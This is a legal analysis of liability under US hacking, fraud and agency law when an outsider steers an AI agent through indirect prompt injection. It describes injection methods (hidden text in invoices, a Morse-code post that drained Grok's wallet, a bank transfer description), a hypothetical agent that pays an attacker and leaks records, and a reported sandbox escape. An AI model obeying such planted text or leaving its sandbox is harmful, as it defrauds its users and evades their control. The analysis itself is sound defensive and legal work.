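# Legal responsibility when a manipulated AI agent acts within its granted permissions

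## How an outsider can steer an AI agent that stays within its permissions

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, tools and accounts to carry out tasks for a person or firm. Businesses connect agents to mailboxes, supplier databases and payment systems. An outsider without a password to any of these can still steer the agent by placing instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read while working. The agent may then make payments, send out files or delete records. The bank or mail server that receives the request has no technical reason to refuse it, because the credentials are valid and the settings allow the action.

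Hacking statutes, agency law (the rules on acting for someone else), payment rules, negligence and product liability, contract, and insurance all bear on the resulting loss. Most of these bodies of law developed around intruders who break into accounts and insiders who abuse their access. A manipulated agent fits neither description well, because the attacker never enters the account and the software that uses it has no intentions a court could readily judge.

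### Tools and credentials

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of leading AI developers), offers a working definition: a system that uses external tools to pursue goals for a user. That covers chat assistants that can run code, agents that browse the web, coding agents, and custom agents that outside developers build from kits.

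The language model inside an agent only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, acts on that text. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the task and a list of available tools. When the model's output names a tool and its inputs, such as a search term for an inbox or the amount and account number for a payment, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

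Whoever sets up the agent gives it access, commonly through a standard called OAuth 2.0. That person signs in to the mail or payment service once and approves the connection, and the service issues a token that the harness attaches to every later request. The service checks that the token is valid and covers this kind of request, but it cannot check why the agent made the request. The Frontier Model Forum points out that OAuth and similar identity systems are designed on the assumption that software behaves predictably and has a single identified party behind it. Both parts of that assumption are less reliable for an agent that reads mail from strangers.

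### Indirect prompt injection

The model receives one stream of text that combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the tools have fetched. SQL injection, an older kind of attack, helps show why this matters. Someone types database commands into a web form that expects a name, and a badly written site runs them. Programmers solved the problem with parameterised queries, which mark the form's contents as data so that the database cannot execute them.

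David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why language models have no equivalent fix. A model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far, without any built-in separation between instructions and data. In his example, recruitment software asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden line from the candidate telling the model to approve it. Developers can label outside text or train models to give it less weight, which makes such attacks less likely to succeed. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness, and OpenAI likewise called a full solution unlikely in a statement quoted in Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions*.

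Prompt injection is direct when the person using the system types the malicious text, and indirect when the text is in material that the system retrieves. An outsider can use the indirect form because it requires no access to the system. The attacker writes an instruction into something the agent is likely to read, such as an email, and often hides it from people with white text, a tiny font or characters that mail programs do not display. When the user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as dealing with the morning's mail, the harness fetches the message and puts its contents into the prompt, which can include the hidden part. If the model's next output follows the planted instruction, the harness runs the tool named in that output, with the user's credentials.

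Many agents keep a memory of earlier work. The Frontier Model Forum warns that planted text can remain in that memory and affect an agent's actions long after the original source is gone.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler used its own permission to write the output there for him, which destroyed the billing information.

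Hardy argued that the compiler worked for two parties, with permissions from each, and could not indicate which permission it was using for which task. His remedy was the "capability", a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a token for his output file. If he had no right to write to the billing file, he would have had no token for it.

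An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its user's bank login has much the same problem as Tymshare's compiler, but the agent's is harder to fix. The compiler used its two powers at identifiable points in its code, so a programmer could separate them. A language model mixes the user's wishes with the stranger's text, which is why David C describes such a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He cites a simple design rule: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule would work, but it would also block legitimate tasks. A stranger who emails an invoice has no power to pay it from the user's account, so an agent under this rule could read the invoice but not pay it.

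Hardy also asked who was to blame. He concluded that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the licence to write in the system directory. For a lawyer, this suggests shifting the inquiry from the program to whoever decided what it could access.

### Documented incidents

The clearest reported loss occurred on May 4, 2026, and involved two AI systems. Bankrbot, which belongs to the cryptocurrency service Bankr, transfers digital tokens when people ask it to in posts on the social network X. xAI's chatbot Grok also answers on X, and its account had a wallet because Bankr automatically creates one for every account that interacts with it. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, an attacker posted a message in Morse code, Grok's public reply translated it into plain English and tagged Bankrbot,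 and Bankrbot treated the reply as an order. It sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000.

Bankr's statement in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* confirms that a prompt injection made Grok issue the transfer instruction. Bankr's founder added that an earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored replies from Grok to prevent this, but that the block was lost in a rewrite. He said 80% of the money had been returned. A group called the DRB Task Force disputes that the attacker returned it out of goodwill, telling BeInCrypto's readers that he offered the money back only after the community had obtained his personal details.

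The case is an imperfect example of an agent acting within its permissions. Before the attack, the wallet had received a membership token that switched on Bankr's full transfer functions, and according to BeInCrypto the attacker himself had sent it as a gift. So the transfer was permitted when it happened, but apparently because the attacker had first widened the permissions. Some details also remain uncertain, because the attacker's message is gone from X and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes most of the steps with the word "reportedly".

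A campaign from the following autumn comes closer to everyday business. Sublime Security, an email security firm, published its findings on October 26, 2026, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes them in detail. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and enclosed invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a real cybersecurity company, with a fabricated thread and a discount about to expire. This was standard invoice fraud, except that the emails also contained an instruction, invisible to people but readable by an AI agent, to forward the message and its PDF to what looked like the target firm's own accounts payable address. One forwarded email might have been enough for the fraud to succeed, since staff there would have received the false invoice from a colleague's mailbox. When Sublime Security tested the message on several models, some did not mention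 the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some identified the attack and advised reporting it. Trent mentions no firm that lost money.

In the third case, a test, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that they sent a customer of the Dutch online bank bunq €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer later asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the assistant also fetched the description, and its answer could become a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. There was no real victim, and the testers' company sells this kind of protection, but the test shows that an attacker needs only two cents and a text field that the bank itself delivers.

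It is harder to say how common such attacks are. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection they saw in real email tried to fool security software into passing a message as harmless. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an example from September 2025, a false Booking.com invoice with hidden text meant to get it classified as "benign". More recent reports concern agents that can act. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency, and *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers emails written to manipulate both the human recipient and the AI assistant. Those who discovered these attacks are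 nearly all security vendors, which see a great deal of hostile email but also have products to sell, so their findings are better evidence that attempts occur than of how many succeed.

### Permission, authority and authorization

One company seldom builds and runs an agent alone. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish between companies that supply models, companies that supply agents, and the person or firm that delegates the task. The model developer trained the underlying model. The provider builds and supplies the agent, often using a model bought from another company. The deployer is the business that uses the agent and sets its permissions, and the user is the person or firm for whom it performs a task. In commerce, the deployer and user are frequently the same. A platform owns a website or service on which the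 agent acts. The attacker has no relationship with any of them. Control over the agent is divided. A model developer can train the model to resist planted text but may not know which accounts it will reach. A deployer knows the accounts and can quickly lower a payment limit, but usually cannot alter the model.

Disputes between these parties often depend on the meaning of three words that people use interchangeably. Permission is what the agent's credentials and settings technically allow it to do. Authority, in agency law, is the power to act for another person, the principal, in a way that legally binds them. Authorization, in hacking statutes, is the right to enter a computer or part of it.

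If a bookkeeper, a human agent, has a login to the company's bank account that works for transfers to any payee, she has technical permission to pay herself a bonus, but her employer has given her no authority to do so. Whether she also used the bank's computer without authorization is a separate question, and the answer may well be no even if she has to repay all the money.

Permission, authorization and authority diverge more easily when the agent is software. Khanna observes that a manipulated agent passes every access check legitimately, on valid credentials, while the attacker, who has only written text into his own material, passes none. Arguing that the company authorized a payment because its settings allowed it therefore assumes the point in dispute. Authority is also hard to establish, because an agency relationship rests on agreement between two parties and, as Gabison and Xian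 note, present AI agents cannot give genuine consent. Engineers add to the confusion by using these terms differently. Hardy, for example, wrote of the compiler's "authority" when he meant what the operating system would let it do, which is permission.

### Telling manipulation from other failures

A payment to the wrong account looks the same on a bank statement whatever caused it. An agent can make a mistake without any attacker being involved. The Frontier Model Forum describes agents that carry out a harmless request in a way the user never intended. An agent can also exceed its operator's limits without an outsider steering it, as in the intrusion covered by Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026). Or it can follow the instructions of a criminal user. Ofonagoro's *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (2026) reports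 on a single operator who used agents to automate more than 100 attacks and compromise 27 organizations. A manipulated agent, by contrast, has an honest user and stays within its permissions, but acts on an outsider's text. Each of these facts needs proof, because an employee who has stolen from the firm has good reason to blame a hidden instruction.

The most useful record is a log of the model's inputs and outputs, its tool calls, and its requests to other services. David C recommends keeping these logs to detect attacks, and they are equally useful for investigating an attack afterwards. If an account number appears in the prompt only inside a stranger's email, and the next output orders a payment to that number, the payment is unlikely to be a simple error. If the user typed the number, there is reason to suspect the user.

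Investigators also need the source of the instruction in its raw form, because a printout or screenshot of the email omits the part that matters. The source may also disappear, as the Morse code post did before CryptoSlate could examine it. Investigators need the agent's settings and a history of changes to them, which show what the agent could do on the day and who had made that possible. In the Bankr case, that history distinguishes an agent that stayed within its limits from one whose limits the attacker had changed. If the agent has a memory, investigators need its contents too.

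If the agent behaves normally when the email is run through it again, that does not rule out manipulation on the first run, because a model's behaviour can vary between trials of the same prompt, as Gabison and Xian point out. The harness is the natural place to keep the logs, so if the provider runs the harness, the firm that lost the money may have to ask a possible defendant for the evidence.

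### The invoice case

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to manage its supplier accounts. It bought the agent from a provider, which built it on another company's model, so the wholesaler is both user and deployer. The settings let the agent read email, edit supplier details and pay invoices of up to $50,000 without asking anyone. It can also send messages and look up customers.

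The wholesaler owes one of its suppliers $48,000. An attacker emails an invoice that appears to come from that supplier and contains text hidden from human readers. While processing the email, the agent follows the hidden text. It replaces the supplier's bank details with the attacker's, pays the $48,000 into his account, leaving the supplier unpaid, and sends him 2,000 customer records. The agent does all this within its limits, using only credentials the wholesaler gave it.

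The sum is realistic. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of over a million emails, aimed at human staff, that asked accounts payable departments to transfer nearly $50,000 and included a fabricated invoice. The wholesaler's agent also has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Some practitioners call this dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta", and the Frontier Model Forum cites a proposal that no agent should have all three at once. The wholesaler's agent has a payment tool as well.

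The first question about this loss is whether the attacker committed an offence under US hacking law, even though he never logged in to anything. The next is whether the wholesaler or the provider did, since their software did log in, and whether statutes in other countries give different answers. It must then be settled whether the agent's acts bind the wholesaler or make it liable to the supplier and the customers. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* asked in December 2026 who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent into paying, and the same question applies to the $48,000 here. A court may also have to decide whether the wholesaler was careless or the agent defective. Contracts and insurance can then shift the loss again. The last question is whether the party that finally bears the loss could have prevented it, and now has a reason to prevent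 similar ones.

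## Whether the person who manipulated the agent broke US hacking law

The attacker in the invoice case almost certainly committed wire fraud, a federal crime, because he used a false invoice to take $48,000 over the internet. It is much less certain whether he also broke the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because most of its offences require access to a computer and he only sent an email. The question also matters to the wholesaler, because the CFAA lets victims sue and the wire fraud statute does not.

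### The two access offences

At first sight, two of the offences in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* fit the theft of the records and the money. Section 1030(a)(2)(C) covers anyone who obtains information from a "protected computer" by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding their authorized access. The Supreme Court has read "protected computer" to include at least every computer that connects to the internet. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for private financial gain.

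Section 1030(a)(4) makes it a crime to knowingly, and with intent to defraud, access a protected computer without authorization or exceed authorized access, if doing so furthers the fraud and the offender obtains something of value. The maximum prison sentence for a first offence is five years.

Most of this is easy to prove in the invoice case. The 2,000 customer records are information, the $48,000 is a thing of value, and the attacker wanted both. It is harder to prove the elements that the two offences share, which are that he did "access" a computer and that he did so "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Congress defined only "exceeds authorized access", which means using legitimate access to a computer to obtain or alter information that one is not entitled to obtain or alter.

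### Van Buren and the closed gate

The leading case on the phrase "exceeds authorized access," *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), involved an insider. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to search a police database for information to sell. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction 6–3. According to the holding in SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, a person exceeds authorized access when he enters a computer with authorization and then obtains information from areas of it, such as files, folders or databases, that are off-limits to him. Van Buren was allowed to access the database, so his improper purpose made no difference.

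Writing for the Court, Justice Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a system, and either can or cannot enter a given area within it. In a footnote that the Cato Institute highlights, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies count too. This could matter for agents. If the wholesaler had told its agent in writing never to change a supplier's bank details based on an email, but had left on the setting that allowed such changes, a court would have to decide whether the written instruction was a gate.

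Khanna argues that indirect prompt injection falls outside this test, because only the agent passes through the gates, and it has proper credentials for each one. Khanna adds that an agent has no state of mind that could meet the requirement of acting "intentionally". On this view, the attack succeeds without anyone exceeding authorized access. The invoice case fits the argument well, because the wholesaler's agent had access to the mailbox, the supplier database and the bank account, and the attacker never tried to log in to any of them.

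Sending an email to a business is not normally unauthorized access. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union's email campaign disrupted a building company's systems. The Sixth Circuit dismissed the claims that depended on unauthorized access because the company had not adequately alleged that the union lacked authorization to email it.

### Whose access it was

Khanna's argument works against a charge of exceeding authorized access. It is less convincing against a charge of access without authorization, which, according to SCOTUSblog, Barrett's opinion associates with outside hackers. The attacker was an outsider who had no account with the wholesaler and no right to open its database or use its bank login. The agent's entry was legitimate because it used the wholesaler's credentials, but those credentials gave the attacker no rights. His lack of authorization is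 therefore fairly clear, and the real dispute is whether he accessed anything.

A prosecutor would say that he did so through the agent. If he had stolen a password and opened the database himself, he would clearly have committed an offence. He obtained the same records by getting the wholesaler's software to open it on his instructions. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), consider a version of this argument in which the innocent user becomes "simply a tool or conduit" for the attacker. They apply it to attackers who poison a model's training data, call it a novel theory, and are unsure that a court would accept it.

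A general rule of federal criminal law gives the theory more support. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), anyone who willfully causes an act is punishable as if he had committed it himself, provided the act would be an offence if he or another person performed it directly. The rule covers people who act through someone innocent. The attacker would commit an offence if he entered the wholesaler's database and bank account himself, so under this rule it does not matter what the agent was entitled to do. The rule also deals with Khanna's point about intention, because the attacker's state of mind is what counts.

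Legal scholarship on passwords supports the same conclusion. Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, argues that where a computer owner requires authentication, such as a password, access is authorized only for the account holder and people acting on the account holder's behalf. For example, he gave an assistant the password to a Gmail account so that she could collect his students' assignments, and she was authorized while she did that. Someone who uses a shared password for her own ends is, in Kerr's view, in the same position as someone who guessed or stole it. The attacker in the invoice case got the agent to use the wholesaler's credentials entirely for his own ends. But Kerr was discussing people who enter the password themselves, so his rule helps only if a court first accepts that the agent's access was also the attacker's.

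#### Database injection and intended function

Kerr also treats SQL injection as unauthorized access, which is a useful comparison because the attacker steals no password. An outsider types database commands into a web form, and the victim's own server runs them with its own privileges. Kerr calls this illegal because it exploits a security flaw and uses the system contrary to its intended function. He compares it to entering a house through the chimney.

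Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, extends the comparison to prompt injection. He argues that both techniques make a system do something its code would normally prevent. He had in mind people who type prompts into a chatbot to get forbidden content, such as malicious code. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) disagrees about such users, arguing that someone who rephrases a question until the model answers has not bypassed a real code restriction or faked a password, so calling him a hacker is a stretch. That objection is persuasive for chatbots but has less force in the invoice case, because the chatbot's user is entitled to use the chatbot and evades only a rule about content, while the wholesaler's bank account was behind a login that the attacker could not have passed.

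The comparison with SQL injection is also imperfect. An SQL attacker sends his command directly to the server he wants to control, whereas the invoice attacker sends an email and waits for the victim's agent to fetch it. This again raises the question of who accessed the system.

Kerr took the idea of intended function from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, in part through a flaw in the email program SENDMAIL. It spread far faster than he had expected and crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Dealing with it cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris argued that he had at most exceeded his authorization, because he was allowed to send email to other computers on the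 network. The court disagreed, reasoning that he had found a hole in SENDMAIL that gave him a way into other people's computers, and had not used the program "in any way related to" its intended function.

Much of this helps a prosecutor in the invoice case. Morris's program got into the computers that crashed without him logging in to each one, partly by exploiting software that their owners were running for an ordinary purpose. His right to send email was no defence. But the precedent has limits. The court decided only that the evidence allowed the jury to convict, and that evidence included the worm's password guessing. The invoice attacker, unlike Morris, was also really sending mail.

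An agent's intended function is also harder to define. SENDMAIL was supposed to deliver messages, and running a stranger's program was clearly not part of that. But the wholesaler's agent is supposed to read invoices from outsiders and act on them. A defence lawyer would argue that language models work by responding to text, and that engineers themselves see no firm line inside a model between instructions and data. A prosecutor would answer that the wholesaler wanted an agent that paid genuine bills, and that a sender with an honest payment instruction has no reason to hide it from human readers. The prosecutor's argument seems more persuasive, but only because the text was hidden. An attacker who wrote "our bank details have changed" in plain view would have a stronger defence.

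#### The manipulated program and the persuaded employee

The argument from § 2(b) is the strongest of these replies. It focuses on the attacker's rights and intentions, where the facts are worst for him, and it does not depend on how closely a language model resembles a database or a mail program.

The § 2(b) argument may cover too much conduct. A fraudster who telephones a bookkeeper, pretends to be a supplier and persuades her to log in and pay him has also caused an innocent person to use a computer for his benefit. If § 2(b) makes the person who manipulated the agent a hacker, it is hard to see why it would not make the fraudster one too, and much ordinary telephone fraud would then become a hacking offence. Albert and colleagues compare some prompt injection to a thief who stands outside a closed door and fools the person inside into telling him secrets. They note that this kind of trickery,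 which security specialists call social engineering, rarely leads to CFAA liability after *Van Buren*. A court that wanted to keep the statute narrow could reject the § 2(b) argument for this reason.

The prosecutor would therefore need a reason to treat a manipulated program differently from a persuaded employee. The best reason is that the bookkeeper makes a decision. She could have checked the supplier's number, and the login she uses remains hers in a meaningful sense. Software that receives a command and carries it out is closer to SENDMAIL. The strength of this argument may depend on how the wholesaler's agent works in practice, and as agents get better at weighing suspicious messages, they will look more like the bookkeeper.

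### Sending a command that causes damage

Section 1030(a)(5)(A) avoids much of this because it does not mention access. The offender must knowingly cause the transmission of a "program, information, code, or command" and, by doing so, intentionally damage a protected computer without authorization. If the offence causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year, a first offender faces up to ten years in prison, more than under either access offence.

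There is some doubt about who transmits the malicious text. Albert and colleagues point out that with indirect injection, the innocent user arguably passes it to the model. This argument is reasonable for a web page that an agent happens to visit, but weaker for an email, which the attacker himself sends to the wholesaler's mail server. Khanna raises the related problem that the chain of causes runs through the agent's own decision-making. Courts have accepted some indirect routes, though. In a 2001 case against Intuit, a federal court in California found that the company had knowingly caused a transmission by placing cookies, small files that let it retrieve information later, on the plaintiffs' computers.

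Courts have also not settled whether an English sentence can be a "command". Albert and colleagues think it probably can, and cite a 2023 decision, *United States v. Singla*, in which the court described the items listed in the statute as "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something". The main evidence on the other side comes from a 2008 hearing. Boston's transit authority tried to stop students from giving a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free, arguing that the talk would be a transmission of information that damaged its computers. The judge thought "information" should take its meaning from the technical words around it, but the case settled before he could explain this in an opinion. Even on his narrower reading, text that an attacker wrote to make software operate a payment tool is much closer to a command than a conference talk is.

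A defendant might also argue that punishing someone for writing plain English violates the First Amendment. Albert and colleagues believe this defence could persuade a court to read the offence narrowly, although they note an appeal court's view that instructions meant to be followed mechanically may have no constitutional protection. The defence would be harder to make if the defendant had hidden the text from human readers.

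The harder requirement is damage, which Congress defined as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. The three things the agent did come out differently:

- Sending out the customer records was probably not damage. The wholesaler still has them, intact, and courts have generally held that disclosing information does not damage it.
- Paying the $48,000 was probably not damage either. The money is gone, but the bank's records correctly show a payment that took place.
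- Replacing the supplier's bank details probably was damage. The wholesaler's database now contains a false account number where there was a true one. The court in *TriTeq Lock* (2012) counted the corruption of electronic files as damage, and the Sixth Circuit in *Pulte Homes* described integrity as an uncorrupted condition.

The strongest hacking charge may therefore rest on the change to the supplier's record, the act that by itself cost the wholesaler least. If the attacker had told the agent to pay a new account once and leave that record alone, much of the case under § 1030(a)(5)(A) would disappear. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), an earlier paper on which Siva Kumar also worked, suggests a way around this by treating a bank's financial loss as the damage when an altered image fools the bank's system. That is hard to reconcile with a definition of damage that concerns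 data and systems and does not mention money.

### Khanna's proposed amendment

Albert and colleagues compare types of prompt injection and find liability clearest when someone with no right to use an AI system gets in and types a malicious prompt to extract information. If the person has an account, as most users of public chatbots do, the result is uncertain because it is unclear whether the prompt box and the model behind it are separate "areas" under *Van Buren*. Liability under the access offences is even less likely for indirect injection, because the person whose software does the accessing is innocent and unaware of what is happening. They conclude that there is often a reasonable but not definitive case for liability.

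They were thinking mainly of harm to the AI system itself, such as a corrupted memory or a service that stops working for other users. In the invoice case, the manipulation harms the accounts connected to the model but not the model itself. Their doubts about access and intent apply fully, but they did not analyze the kind of damage that looks most promising as a basis for liability here, a false entry in the victim's own database.

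Khanna would amend the statute rather than wait for courts to interpret it more broadly. He proposes that "exceeds authorized access" include cases in which someone compels an authorized system to act outside its user's sanctioned objectives. This would close the gap he identifies, but it has two difficulties. First, the phrase describes the conduct of whoever does the accessing, so a carelessly drafted amendment could describe the wholesaler, whose software went beyond its task, better than the attacker. Second, liability would depend on what the user wanted the system to do. *Van Buren* moved the law away from that kind of inquiry, partly sparing people with valid logins from prosecution over their purposes. A narrower amendment could cover anyone who intentionally causes another person's software to enter a computer that he could not lawfully enter himself, but it would largely restate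 what § 2(b) arguably provides already.

### What courts have decided so far

No court is known to have ruled on whether planting instructions for someone else's agent violates the CFAA. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) calls the Act's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question". The closest litigation concerns direct injection. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical information, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in Massachusetts. It alleged that the defendants violated the CFAA by using stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injection attacks to extract trade secrets. Pathway asked the court to dismiss the CFAA claim, arguing among other things that the Act does not apply to public websites.

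The court never had to answer this question, because OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025, after Pathway was bought by Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing separately. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, meaning that OpenEvidence could bring the claims again, and that it planned to pursue them in the Doximity suit. OpenEvidence settled a third case, against Veracity Health, about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). In the Doximity case, Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* lists a request for dismissal in September 2025 and accusations against OpenEvidence in November, but no ruling on hacking. Even a ruling there might do little to resolve the invoice case, because OpenEvidence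 accuses its rivals of using its system themselves, with stolen credentials. Amazon's better-known CFAA case against Perplexity is even less similar to the invoice case, because it concerns an agent's own provider.

One American court has penalized a litigant for hiding instructions to AI, though not under hacking law. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, decided in Connecticut on August 6, 2026. A man representing himself had put white text on a white background in his court filings, telling any AI that reviewed them to agree with him. The judge noticed odd gaps on the printed pages and withdrew the man's right to file electronically. He relied on the court's inherent authority and the rule that filings must be made in good faith. The case did not involve access to a computer, but it shows that a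 judge can see concealed text as deliberate deception, which would help prove intent.

Bush and Gray mention no criminal prosecution for prompt injection. They were writing for company lawyers, so their silence is weak evidence that no one has been prosecuted for it.

### Wire fraud

A prosecutor would probably start with wire fraud, rather than the CFAA, when charging the invoice attacker. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) notes that federal prosecutors can use several other statutes against computer-related crime, and *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* predicts that wire fraud charges will accompany CFAA charges against people who attack AI systems. Wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. § 1343, requires a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretenses and an interstate electronic communication that helps to carry it out. The offense does not depend on access,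 authorization or damage to data. It carries up to 20 years in prison.

The attacker sent an invoice in a real supplier's name and asked for money he was not owed. That is a false pretence whether a bookkeeper or an agent reads it. The offence is the scheme itself, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone believed the lie or that the money arrived. The senders of the emails that Sublime Security found could therefore be guilty even if no agent forwarded one.

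Wire fraud is harder to apply when the attacker gives an order without lying. The Morse code post in the Bankr incident was apparently just an instruction to transfer tokens. A prosecutor would have to argue that the instruction falsely implied that the sender had the right to give it, or that the whole arrangement was a deception. Customer records raise a different problem, because the government must show that they are property. Neither problem arises with the $48,000.

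### Suing the attacker

The wholesaler needs the CFAA more than the prosecutor does. Under § 1030(g), anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue the violator within two years, but for a purely financial injury the loss must total at least $5,000 in a one-year period. The stolen $48,000 probably does not count towards that figure, because Congress defined loss as the reasonable costs of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems, plus lost revenue and similar harm from an interruption of service. Albert and colleagues note that the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* tied the term to technological harm.

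The wholesaler would have to reach $5,000 with other costs, such as paying an investigator to work out what the agent read and did, correcting the supplier's details, and checking for further changes. An investigation of any size would probably be enough. The wholesaler could then seek compensation for its economic damages and argue that these include the $48,000. The attacker would argue that economic damages, like the loss, must result from harm to a computer.

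The wholesaler would first have to prove a violation, with all the doubts described above. Its best argument might be weaker in a civil case, because section 2(b) determines whom the government may punish, and it is less clear that someone guilty only under that rule is a "violator" whom a private party can sue. A trade secret claim might be simpler if the customer records were valuable because they were secret and the wholesaler had taken reasonable care to protect them. Such a claim requires that the information was acquired by "improper means", and Bush and Gray think that tricking an AI system into disclosing protected information would probably count.

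All of these claims are useful only against a defendant who can be found and can pay. The invoice attacker used another company's name and an account that he could empty within hours, and he may be in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce. According to the DRB Task Force, recovery in the Bankr incident depended on the community identifying the attacker. A conviction does not guarantee repayment either, because the CFAA's forfeiture provisions send the proceeds to the United States government. The wholesaler also cannot use the Act to recover from the provider for building an agent that strangers can manipulate, because Congress excluded claims for negligent software design.

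## Whether the agent's own user or maker broke US hacking law

Unlike the attacker, the wholesaler's agent logged in to the bank's computers. If that access was unauthorized, the bank could have a CFAA claim against the wholesaler or the provider that built the agent. A prosecutor could in theory charge either.

The closest precedent is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided in August 2026, in which the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider who "accesses" a website through an AI agent. The case involved no attacker, so the court did not have to deal with manipulation, but its reasoning affects everyone involved in the invoice case.

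### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the browser fetches a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant then takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction for the next step, and the Assistant carries out that step in the browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

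Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon store. It also wanted the Assistant to identify itself in the user-agent string, the text that identifies visiting software to a website, so that Amazon could block it. Perplexity declined. According to HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence, Amazon's complaint alleged that Comet sent Chrome's string instead. Technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter did not stop the visits, and in November 2025 Amazon sued under the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

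On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. She found that Perplexity probably lacked authorization because it had the customers' permission but not Amazon's.

Her main authority was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power offered people a single dashboard for their social media accounts, and Facebook users gave it access to theirs. Power carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed authorization from Facebook as well as from the users. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reads the injunction as extending this principle to AI agents, so that a platform could shut out an agent that the account holder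 wanted to use.

The Ninth Circuit soon put the injunction on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and heard argument in June. According to a news report on Stockopedia, the judges looked for the right comparison, and Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

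### The Ninth Circuit's decision

On August 4, 2026, the three judges unanimously lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, which Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) quotes at length. He started from the wording of the offence, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. He read "whoever" as covering people and companies but not software, so the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The one accessing the computer therefore had to be either Perplexity or its user.

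The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. It took "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of one, as the Supreme Court had in *Van Buren*, and found that "Perplexity itself does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers". The user's browser does that. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but in the court's view those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entering Amazon's computers.

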